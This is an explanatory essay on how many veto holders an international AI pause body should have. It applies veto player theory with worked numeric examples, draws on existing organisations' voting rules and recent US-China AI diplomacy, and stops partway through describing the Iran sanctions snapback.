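# How many veto holders an international AI pause should have

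## What would a body that can halt AI decide, and who would hold a veto?

In an international AI pause, states would sign a treaty, the pause agreement, to temporarily stop developing the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. Several drafts would also set up a standing body of member states that could order a halt, meaning a binding order to stop some or all frontier AI development. No such body exists yet, and the drafts differ on who could block its decisions. Political scientists call an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a veto player, or veto holder. The number of veto holders in an institution affects how quickly it can act and how easily it can reverse its decisions.

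### What a pause agreement would restrict

A pause agreement mainly covers large training runs, in which a model learns from data on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Limits on training lead to controls on the chips, because inspectors who know where the chips are have some idea of who could be training what. The agreement may also cover some research. Better algorithms let a small cluster of chips do what once took a large one, so a cap on computing power alone would become less effective over time.

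Backers of an AI pause want time for safety work to catch up with development. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe AI development as outpacing both government oversight and the companies' own safety measures. Researchers already use AI models to build better models faster, and some see this as the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and could become extremely powerful in a short time. Backers want the pause to be international because a country that halted alone would fall behind its rivals, and because, if the danger is a system that escapes human control, it matters little where that system was built.

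Each rival therefore needs the other to join, and needs a way to check that it has. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion piece for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, security studies researcher Muhammad Amir argues from this against any pause. He grants that the serious proposal is only a conditional slowdown for the most capable systems, triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified by the few states able to build such systems. But he says Washington would not accept a freeze it could not confirm in Beijing, and Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead. Inspectors can look at uranium centrifuges, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy. Amir would settle for restraints that benefit each state whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis line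 between the major powers.

This objection probably has more force against limits on research than against limits on the largest training runs, which still need buildings full of chips. Leicht and Singer treat verification as an unsolved technical problem in a young science, where nobody yet knows what is possible or which tools would be most useful. Verifiability also affects the voting rules, because a state that cannot check on its rivals has more reason to insist on a veto.

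### Four decisions

Once a pause agreement was in force, the body would make four kinds of decision. It would order a halt. It would keep the halt in force, either by voting to renew it or by taking no action. It would relax or end the halt, for all systems or for some. While the halt lasted, it might also permit individual training runs, such as one for a medical model or a safety experiment that needs more computing power than the limit allows.

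The drafters need not use the same voting rule for all of these decisions. Suppose a body has twenty members. Ordering a halt takes eleven votes, renewing it each year takes fourteen, and ending it early takes all twenty. A committee of five members must agree unanimously before anyone starts an exceptional training run. The number of veto holders then depends on the decision. No single member can veto an order or a renewal, though ten members together can block an order and seven can block a renewal. (The smallest group able to stop a decision is called a blocking minority.) All twenty members hold a veto over ending the halt early, and all five committee members hold one over exceptional training runs.

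Existing organisations vary their voting rules by decision in much the same way. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, reports that the World Bank's main lending arm, for example, decides ordinary business by majority but requires 75% of the votes to increase its capital, 80% to add directors and 85% to amend its founding agreement. Forethought describes the overview as a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models. It is more useful for finding out which organisations use which rule than for judging which rules work.

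Every voting rule also needs a default, or status quo, that remains in force if the body decides nothing. Before any halt, development continues by default. During a halt, the default depends on whether the treaty sets an expiry date. If it does, the halt lapses unless the members renew it. Otherwise, it continues until they end it.

### A halt decided by one state

In June 2026 a single government made decisions similar to these. On 9 June the American AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).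 The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic does not say which department signed the order, but Fortune (2026) reported that the partial clearance came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which allowed release to "certain trusted partners". According to a later Fortune story (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then confirmed on X that the government had eased the controls.

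The episode is real, with two qualifications. The directive excluded foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down worldwide. The directive also halted only deployment, since it covered access to two finished models and not the training of new ones. Still, the government ordered the halt, permitted an exception two weeks later and then ended the halt, each as a separate act. Keeping the halt in force apparently took no decision, since neither of Anthropic's posts mentions an expiry date.

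No other state had a vote, although their citizens lost access too. Because only one government had to agree, the stop began within hours and ended after eighteen days. The evidence behind it was open to dispute. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An international body with more veto holders would have been slower to act on the report, and might also have examined it first.

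### The voting rules

Most of the options for drafters of a pause agreement fall under six arrangements. The examples are existing bodies, nearly all of which appear in Forethought's overview.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Example | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member's vote | ITER, the international fusion energy project, for its budget and for new members | Any member |
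| Consensus | No formal objection from any member | NATO | Any member willing to object openly |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | The UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions | Nobody |
| Qualified majority | A set share above half and below all | The Council of the European Union: usually 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population | Nobody |
| Weighted voting | A share of votes that differ in size between members | The International Monetary Fund (IMF): 85% of votes for amendments and quota changes | The United States |
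| Permanent-member veto | A set number of votes, and no permanent member against | The UN Security Council: nine votes of fifteen | Each of the five permanent members |

Unanimity and consensus look alike, and Forethought lists NATO under unanimity. But a reluctant member can stop a decision under strict unanimity by withholding its vote, while under consensus it has to object in front of its allies. A government that mildly dislikes a proposal may prefer to keep quiet.

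The United States can block some decisions at the IMF, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, even though no clause gives it a veto. Members' votes depend largely on their quotas, which follow a formula for the size and openness of their economies. If a decision needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it, and only the United States has that much. Investment decisions need 70%, so blocking them takes more than 30% of the votes, and the United States can't do it alone. Drafters who choose weighted voting therefore create or remove veto holders each time they set a threshold, even if the text never mentions a veto.

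The usual account of how to choose a voting rule, which Forethought takes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, describes a trade-off. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach because more states must agree, but each state runs less risk of being outvoted on something that matters to it. States join unanimity bodies readily but then struggle to act through them. Majority bodies can act more easily, but powerful states hesitate to join them. Weighted voting suits powerful states and makes weaker ones wary.

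In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to figures for 266 organisations that Forethought reproduces. In a larger dataset of roughly 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, unanimity is associated with small memberships and security matters. A body for halting AI would deal with security and might well start small, so the kinds of agreement states have been willing to sign in the past suggest it would require unanimity. Forethought also cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations rated their organisations' problem-solving lower where decisions required consensus. The survey measured perceptions, so it is only weak evidence that consensus makes organisations less effective.

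### Stability, decisiveness and capture

These rules can be compared on three properties. The first is stability, which is how hard it is to move policy away from the status quo, whatever that is. Stability is not necessarily good, because a very stable body would find it equally hard to start a halt when development is the default and to end a halt that continues until members repeal it.

Decisiveness is the body's ability to reach a decision in time. A rule that reliably produces decisions is still useless if the vote comes after the training run has finished. Intelsat, which ran the early international communications satellites, had a voting rule that limited delay. Under its interim agreements, an important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could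 find without any European vote. The Europeans could therefore jointly delay a decision for 60 days but not block it.

A member is captured when a company, another state or a domestic interest controls its vote through payment, pressure or dependence. With AI, dependence may matter more than bribery. Singer observes that US AI companies have become central collaborators in national security and that firms such as Anthropic supply the advanced systems the government is now adopting. A government voting on a halt could therefore be voting on the development of tools its own agencies rely on, though this does not show that any company controls a government's position.

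### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a body that could halt AI. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk and to warn each other. The talks go back to President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

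In September several leaders of AI companies called for slower frontier development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering", and Leicht described Trump as uninterested in the idea. But at the Trump–Xi summit in Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements side by side. The statements match almost word for word, except that the American one has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one has "AI".

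Neither passage limits training runs or chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

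The next meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Washington had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before they met. BigGo Finance is a minor outlet, so its report of the guardrails is weak evidence of a real change in policy.

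Britain has the most ambitious plan now on offer from a government. It will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
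- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham's announcement does not propose a body that could order a halt, so it has no voting rule. The compact could still matter later, because a body that votes on halts would need the incident reports and independent checks.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can take the lead through its presidency but needs the support of both the United States and China. A pause agreement would also need both. Each is a de facto veto holder, meaning a state that could defeat a decision by refusing to comply, even if it had no formal veto. A treaty that gave no member a formal veto would therefore still have at least two veto holders in practice.

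Their positions could change. Singer expects that China may reconsider as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. An earlier report from the institute, Chatham House (2026), is more pessimistic. It finds that the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible" for now, with the United States and China both putting national advantage first, and it advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and for the chance to coordinate afterward. If a pause agreement comes about that way, its drafters will be in a hurry and will probably use voting rules that have already been proposed.

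## What does veto player theory predict about such a body?

The voting rule the drafters choose will affect how far the body can tighten or loosen its limits on AI. George Tsebelis proposed a general theory of such effects for national governments in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and developed it further in his book *Veto Players* (2002). Scholars had mostly compared governments in pairs, such as presidential with parliamentary ones, or two-party systems with multiparty ones. Tsebelis asked the same question about all of them: whose agreement did each one need to change a policy? The same approach works for a body that does not exist yet, but it requires assumptions about what the members want.

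### Ideal points, winset and core

The theory treats policies as positions on a scale, or on a map if two issues are at stake. Each member has an ideal point, the policy it would choose alone, and it likes other policies less the further they lie from that point. Suppose the body sets limits on frontier development, with strictness running from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a full halt). A member with an ideal point of 3 prefers a limit of 4 to no limit, because 4 is one step from its ideal and 0 is three. It also prefers any other limit below 6 to no limit, and is indifferent at 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. In general, a member with ideal point *i* prefers any policy between *s* and 2*i* − *s* to a status quo of *s*.

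Most decisions need the agreement of several members. The winset is the set of policies that the required coalition prefers to the status quo, and Tsebelis measures stability by its size. If the winset is empty, nothing can replace the status quo. If it is small, only minor changes are possible, and the members may not think those worth negotiating.

The core is the set of policies that no required coalition would agree to replace. When policies lie on a single scale and particular members hold vetoes, the core runs from the lowest to the highest of those members' ideal points, because moving policy in either direction from any point in that range takes it further from what at least one of them wants.

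Giving another member a veto can never enlarge the winset, since any policy that six veto holders accept is also acceptable to the first five. Moving one veto holder further from another along the same line can't enlarge it either. Stability therefore tends to rise with the number of veto holders and the distance between them. Many veto holders who are far apart rule out large changes. Having few makes large changes possible but not certain, so a body controlled by one state might still do nothing for years if that state liked things as they were.

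### A body with five members

Suppose the body has five members, with ideal points at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. All of them want some limit short of a full halt. The table compares four voting rules. Under the last rule, the members at 3 and 4 each hold a veto, and a decision needs only their agreement.

| Rule | Core | Limits within reach from 0 | Can members loosen a limit of 5.5? | Limits within reach from 3.5, after every ideal point rises by 3 |
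|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 to 7 | Below 4 | No | Below 6.5 |
| Four of five | 3 to 6 | Below 6 | No | Below 8.5 |
| Three of five | 4 | Below 8 | Yes, to anything above 2.5 | Anything up to a full halt |
| Vetoes for the members at 3 and 4 only | 3 to 4 | Below 6 | Yes, to anything above 2.5 | Below 8.5 |

With no limit in place, the status quo is 0. Under unanimity, the body can only adopt something below 4, because the member at 2 rejects anything from 4 upwards. If a decision takes four votes of five, the others can leave that member out, but they need the member at 3, who accepts only what is below 6. With three votes of five, they need the member at 4, who accepts only what is below 8. The two veto holders can agree on anything below 6. None of the rules produces a full halt, because too few members want anything close to it.

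Now suppose the treaty had set a first limit of 5.5, and the members at 2, 3 and 4 want to loosen it. They are two votes short of unanimity and one vote short of a four-of-five majority, since the member at 6 would like a slightly stricter limit. Under a simple majority, these three could lower the limit to anything above 2.5. The two veto holders could do the same by themselves. In both cases the members at 6 and 7 would object but could not stop the change.

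The last column shows what happens when members learn of new evidence of danger. The limit begins at 3.5, which is stable under every rule except simple majority, where three members would want to raise it slightly. The evidence then raises every ideal point by 3, to 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. All five members now want a stricter limit, so even unanimity allows one. Under unanimity, however, the member at 5 would block any limit of 6.5 or higher, while the middle member wants 7 and the most worried member wants a full halt. Only a simple majority could order a full halt, and it would need the vote of the member at 7, who prefers a halt to the old limit by only half a step.

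Assuming that evidence moves everyone equally is optimistic. Suppose instead that it convinced only the two most worried members, moving them from 6 and 7 to 9 and 10. The limit would stay at 3.5 under three of the four rules. A simple majority could raise it, but only to just below 4.5, because it would need the vote of the member at 4. How many governments believe the evidence may therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

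### Hard to start and hard to lift

For a pause agreement, the theory mainly predicts that vetoes make a halt hard to start and equally hard to lift, unless the treaty reverses the default. After the new evidence, the five members have ideal points from 5 to 10. Under unanimity, they could not move from 3.5 to a full halt. But if a full halt were already in force, the member at 10 could keep it in place alone, even though the other four all wanted to relax it. People who favour vetoes to protect a halt and those who favour them to prevent one are both relying on the fact that vetoes make existing policy hard to change.

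Vetoes protect a status quo only if it lies inside the core, though. Outside the core, the veto holders agree on the direction of change and disagree only about how far to go. With the original ideal points, the strictest member wants only 7, so all five would agree to relax a full halt to any level above 4.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) cites evidence that vetoes preserve good and bad policies alike. Robert Franzese studied budget deficits in advanced industrial countries and found that those with many veto holders kept their existing pattern. Italy's debt and deficits stayed high, while Switzerland's stayed low. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. In federal states, which tend to have more veto holders, inflation stayed low if the country was rich and high if it was developing.

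These findings count against a rival theory in which many veto holders cause overspending because each demands a share of the budget. They are also the best reason to expect a similar symmetry in a body that halts AI. Deficits and inflation differ from a halt in an important way, though, because a government decides its budget every year, while a halt could run for years without a vote. In that time, the members' views and the technology might change a good deal.

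### Why distance can matter more than number

In the example, requiring unanimity among five members has the same effect as giving vetoes only to the members at 2 and 7. In both cases the core is 2 to 7, and the ceiling from a status quo of 0 is just below 4. The three members in between don't change the result, because they accept any change that both outer members accept. Tsebelis says that the outer veto holders "absorb" the inner ones. Under this absorption rule, adding a veto holder inside the existing core leaves the possible outcomes unchanged.

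The rule also holds with two or more issues, where it applies to a newcomer whose ideal point lies inside the shape that the existing veto holders' ideal points mark out. Tsebelis proves by contradiction that such a newcomer can never block a change the others all prefer. Suppose the existing veto holders all prefer some new policy to the status quo and the newcomer does not. A line halfway between the two policies, at right angles to the path from one to the other, then has all the existing veto holders on the new policy's side and the newcomer on the other. The newcomer must therefore lie outside the shape, which contradicts the starting assumption.

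Counting veto holders can therefore be misleading. Three vetoes, held by the members at 3, 4 and 6, give a core of 3 to 6, which is narrower than the core of 2 to 7 given by two vetoes at 2 and 7. *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* (Jahn 2013) illustrates the point with five veto holders who want to spend 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35% of national income on social programmes. A researcher who counts vetoes would record five, while one who follows Tsebelis would record a range of four percentage points and ignore the three holders in the middle.

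For a pause agreement, this suggests that the vetoes that most limit the body's ability to make decisions are those held by states with the most extreme positions. If the United States and China had the most distant positions, and each could block a decision in practice anyway, then giving formal vetoes to states with views between theirs would not make the body less decisive. Drafters might find that useful, because a veto could persuade a hesitant state to sign.

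An absorbed veto holder can later become a real obstacle. The French president has to sign government ordinances, which makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When a right-wing majority governed alongside the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign, and the government had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. A state whose veto was harmless in one decade could likewise elect a government with very different views on AI in the next, and by then the treaty would be hard to amend.

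### A qualified majority as one veto holder

Under the four-of-five rule, no single member's agreement is necessary, so no member is a veto holder. Tsebelis treats the whole group as one collective veto holder. Its agreement depends on its pivots, the members whose votes complete or break the required majority. In the example, the pivot is the member at 3 when the others want a stricter limit and the member at 6 when they want a looser one. The core runs from 3 to 6, as it would if those two members held vetoes.

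Raising the threshold moves the pivots apart. With three votes of five, both pivots are the member at 4, and with five of five they are the members at 2 and 7. Unlike named veto holders, the pivots change when members' opinions do. If the member at 3 became alarmed and moved to 8, the members at 4 and 7 would be the new pivots. No state could count on being able to block a decision, which makes the body more adaptable but probably makes it harder to persuade a great power to accept the rule. Tsebelis uses the example of the European Union, where he credits the move from unanimity to qualified majority voting with speeding up the single market.

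A demanding threshold does little harm in a group that mostly agrees. Suppose the five ideal points were 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps the same middle member but reduces the spread. Four of five members could then agree to move from no limit to any point below 7, compared with any point below 6 before. The core would shrink to the range from 3.5 to 4.5.

Absences can raise the effective voting threshold above the written one. Suppose a treaty requires the votes of more than half of all members, present or not. If a share *a* of them stays away, a proposal needs more than ½ ÷ (1 − *a*) of the votes of those present. That means more than two-thirds with a quarter absent, and more than three-quarters with a third absent. With half absent, even a unanimous vote of those present falls short, because it reaches only exactly half of all members. The European Parliament had this problem, and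 its leaders responded by holding votes on Wednesdays and campaigning against absenteeism.

A member that votes against everything has a similar effect. Suppose the member at 2 decides that the body is illegitimate and votes no on principle, even on proposals it would like. A simple majority of three in five then requires three of the other four members. Only the members at 3 and 4 support loosening the limit of 5.5, so it stays. A government that boycotted a pause agreement in this way could end up keeping the restrictions it disliked.

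### Who makes the proposal

The winset contains every policy that could replace the status quo. To predict which one will, we also need to know who controls the agenda. A member that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose the policy it likes best among those the others will accept.

If the status quo is 0 and decisions require unanimity, the member at 7 would propose a limit just below 4, and the member at 2 would propose 2. Under a simple majority, either member could propose its own ideal point and win, so the limit would be 7 or 2 depending on who proposed it. The right to propose matters more under majority rule because more outcomes can pass, and it doesn't matter at all when no change is possible.

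A veto without the right to propose gives its holder little power. The member at 3 has such a veto under the last rule in the table, yet it can still end up with a limit of almost 6, which it barely prefers to no limit at all. Tsebelis traces this idea to the Roman historian Livy, who described how the plebs' tribunes lost respect because they could only protest by veto while others held executive office. Who makes proposals may therefore matter more than who holds a veto, which drafters could miss if they argue over vetoes and then leave proposals to a secretariat or a scientific panel.

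### Several issues at once

The single scale makes simple majority voting look more stable than it is. A real body would bargain over the size of permitted training runs, the length of a halt, controls on research and the powers of inspectors. With two or more issues, simple majority voting almost never has a core. Tsebelis shows this with three legislators setting budgets for defence and social security. Unless their ideal points lie on a straight line, some pair can always find a combination they both prefer to the current one. A different pair can then replace it with another combination, and the voting can cycle without settling.

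Social choice theorists have found a limit on which policies can defeat the status quo in a majority vote. Every group voting by majority has a small central region, known as the yolk. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, everything that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A single decision maker has a yolk of radius zero. The yolk usually shrinks as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so a large assembly voting by majority behaves roughly like a single decision maker at the centre.

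Under simple majority rule, internal cohesion makes the status quo harder to change, the opposite of its effect under a qualified majority. Closely united members have a small yolk, which leaves less room for change. Scattered members can form more coalitions to defeat the status quo, though a high threshold can prevent this by leaving no coalition large enough. Companies and laboratories would have to plan around a halt, so some protection against shifting majorities is worth having, even for someone who worries mainly about slow decisions.

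### When the body cannot decide

Tsebelis also argues that when institutions are blocked, power passes to the people who interpret their rules. If the veto holders disagree about changing a law, a court can choose any reading between their positions without being overruled. He thinks this is why the US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, decided on school desegregation and reproductive rights. Bureaucracies gain power in the same way. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing parties controlled the two chambers of parliament.

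Somebody at an AI body would have to decide what counts as a frontier system, or whether several smaller training runs are really one large run. In the five-member example, staff working under unanimity could interpret an ambiguous limit as anything from 2 to 7, and the members could not agree to correct them. Under a simple majority, the members would overrule any interpretation except 4. States that insist on a veto to keep control of the body may therefore lose some control to its staff.

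Jahn notes that veto player theory deals poorly with a status quo that changes by itself, as unemployment or trade does. A limit on computing power would change this way, because its effect would weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose a limit written at a strictness of 5.5 had the effect of a 3.5 after a few years. Under unanimity or a four-of-five rule, the members could not restore it, since 3.5 is inside both cores, and they would be left with a looser limit that they had never voted for. A veto preserves a rule's wording, but keeping the wording of a computing limit may not preserve its effect.

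A body that cannot adapt may not last. Tsebelis expects blocked governments to fall in parliamentary systems, and the regime itself to be at greater risk in presidential ones. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that democracies are more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as powerful upper houses, unless the same political forces consistently dominate both houses. States cannot so easily abolish another state's veto, but they can leave a treaty or stop complying with it, and the winset does not measure that kind of instability.

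### Who holds a veto, and what do they want?

*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Steffen Ganghof, 2003) offers the most useful criticism. Ganghof accepts that actors with a veto will use it to further their interests, which he calls common sense. But he has doubts about applying the idea to real cases, where researchers have to decide who the veto holders are, what they want and whether they all behave alike.

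A researcher with enough freedom over these choices can explain almost anything. Giuliano Bonoli found that the British government made significant concessions on pension reform, although it should have had no veto holders outside its own ranks. He explained this by splitting the executive into several players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may have changed their minds about what the reform would cost. An analyst of a pause agreement would have the same freedom. The treaty would name the formal veto holders, but the analyst could add the United States and China as de facto ones, then the states that make advanced chips, then the largest AI companies, and get a different core each time.

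Preferences are harder still, because researchers usually infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes governments want from the policies they think will produce them. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under Labour governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto holder cut less. Ganghof objects that if the American reform changed finance ministers' beliefs everywhere, it should also have changed the beliefs of veto holders inside each country, so their number should hardly have mattered. He reports his own evidence that this happened.

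This objection is strong in the case of AI. Two governments may both want to avoid a catastrophe and disagree only about whether a halt would help, and a serious accident could bring them into agreement within weeks. The theory can be used to work out the effects of such a shift, as the example did by adding 3 to every ideal point, but it does not predict the shift itself. Its forecasts for such a body therefore depend on beliefs that are still changing quickly.

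Ganghof also doubts that a veto holder accepts every improvement, however small. An opposition party may block a bill it mildly likes because the government would get the credit. His sacrifice ratio is the largest distance a party will tolerate between its ideal point and the new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. The standard theory sets this ratio at one. If the member at 2 had a ratio of 0.6, it would accept limits only up to 3.2 instead of 4, and unanimity would be even more restrictive. Rivalry between great powers might well lower the ratio, since a government may care whether its competitor gains more from a deal than it does. A government eager to be seen cooperating could have a ratio above one, and would then accept a deal slightly worse for it than the status quo.

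### Deals outside the vote

The theory also leaves out side payments. A government might accept a limit it dislikes in return for money, access to chips or support on some other issue. Tsebelis does not deny that this happens, but he excludes such deals because they could make almost any outcome acceptable, which would make systematic analysis impossible. That is a good reason to leave them out of the theory, but states might still make them.

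In the example, suppose each step on the scale is worth the same amount of money to every member. Moving from no limit to a limit of 7 leaves the members at 2 and 3 worse off by four steps in total and the other three better off by thirteen. The winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, so the unanimity rule that seemed to cap the limit at just below 4 would allow 7. Such deals could also loosen limits. Moving from 5.5 to 4 leaves the members at 6 and 7 worse off by three steps in total and the others better off by four and a half.

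Cores that leave out payments therefore probably overstate how stable a body would be. The size of the overstatement depends on whether states can trust the promises they receive. Money is easy to hand over at the time of the vote, but a promise to share the benefits of AI ten years later is worth little to a government that doubts it.

### Tests on national legislation

Nobody can test the theory on a body for halting AI. The nearest large set of evidence concerns national governments in Western Europe, where the parties in a coalition usually count as the veto holders. The results are mixed.

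In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) studied laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen countries from 1981 to 1991. As he had predicted, governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. According to Ganghof, however, the most divided government produced only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He adds that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain. Three of these had more time to pass laws because they were in office for a very long time.

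Ganghof's deeper complaint is that the test could not have failed. Tsebelis had no direct measure of what each party wanted on labour law, so he relied on experts' placements of parties on a left-right scale. Ganghof thinks that if the results had contradicted the theory, most people would have blamed the measure rather than the theory.

A much larger later study, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), covered about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in thirteen countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. The reforms came from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, checked against OECD surveys. Across all types of government, ideological distance between the parties did not reliably reduce the number of reforms. It did so only in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that hold a majority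 but would lose it if any party left.

That exception makes sense because in a coalition with more parties than it needs, the others can outvote one of them, and a minority government has to find support in the opposition. Tsebelis had argued that surplus parties still count because ignoring a partner is politically damaging, and that minority governments can usually get their way in parliament. The data give little support to either claim. The theory does best where it is clear whose agreement is necessary and sufficient. If a treaty named its veto holders, their agreement would be necessary, but it would not be sufficient if there were also de facto veto holders.

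Angelova and colleagues also found that governments passed more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when their own positions were further from existing policy. Both results were robust. A pause agreement might likewise depend more on whether something goes visibly wrong with AI than on its voting rule, though the rule would still affect how far members could go in response.

Other tests have had mixed results. Tsebelis and Eric Chang, in a study reviewed by Angelova and colleagues, found that budgets in 19 OECD countries changed less between 1973 and 1990 where veto holders were further apart. In Ireland, Richard Conley and Marija Bekafigo found only a marginal effect on significant bills between 1949 and 2000. Bernhard Boockmann's study, the closest to international agreements, examined whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 conventions of the International Labour Organization,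 the UN agency for work, and found no support for the theory's predictions. This is weak evidence against the theory, because ratifying a labour convention is a much smaller step than halting an industry, and governments may sign one that changes little at home. But it does suggest caution in applying results from national parliaments to treaties.

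## Does it matter whether a veto blocks a halt or blocks its end?

It matters a great deal, because a veto protects whatever stays in force when members cannot agree. A veto can prevent a halt if members must agree to start one, or prolong a halt if they must agree to end it.

| Default | One objector can block a decision | Only many objectors together can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues unless the body acts | Any member can prevent a halt | A halt can begin over a few objections |
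| Development stops unless the body acts | Any member can keep a halt in force | A halt can end over a few objections |

The bottom row describes a reversed default, a rule under which a measure takes effect or stays in force unless the body votes against it. States have agreed to such rules for sanctions, weapons inspections, trade disputes and seabed mining. In practice, the rules have mostly been less automatic than their wording suggests.

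### When the default decides the outcome

Suppose the five members from the earlier example, with ideal points at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, can choose only between no limit (0) and a full halt (10). The members at 6 and 7 prefer the halt, and the other three prefer no limit. If changing the default takes unanimity or four votes of five, neither side has enough votes, so development continues if that is the default and stops if a halt is the default. Under a simple majority, the three members who prefer no limit win whichever default applies.

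More generally, suppose that changing the default takes *q* votes out of *n*, and that *h* members want a halt. The default decides the outcome whenever neither side has *q* votes, which happens when *h* is more than *n* − *q* and less than *q*. That leaves 2*q* − *n* − 1 possible values of *h*. In a body of twenty, there is one such value if a decision takes eleven votes (an even split), seven if it takes fourteen, and nineteen if it must be unanimous. The drafters can therefore almost ignore the default under a simple majority, but under unanimity it decides every case in which the members disagree.

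The effect is smaller if the members can compromise. Under unanimity, as before, the five members could move from no limit to anything below 4, or from a full halt to anything above 4. The result would be between 2 and 4 if the default is no limit, and between 4 and 7 if it is a full halt, depending on who makes the proposal. With most real reversed defaults, though, members vote yes or no and have little room for this kind of bargaining.

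### How the Iran snapback works

In the best-known example, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 over its nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), Germany and the European Union. Iran would restrict its nuclear work and admit inspectors, and the Council would lift the sanctions.

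The negotiators most worried about Iranian cheating saw a problem. If Iran broke the deal, the Council would have to vote for new sanctions, and they could not count on the votes. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes how they insisted on a clause that would let any one state in the deal bring the old sanctions back. The Council included it in Resolution 2231, and people soon called it the snapback. It has five steps:

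1. A state in the deal takes its complaint through the deal's own dispute procedure, which lasts up to 35 days unless everyone agrees to extend it.
2. If that fails, the state notifies the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance" of the deal.
3. A Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
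4. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
5. Unless the draft passes, six old sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

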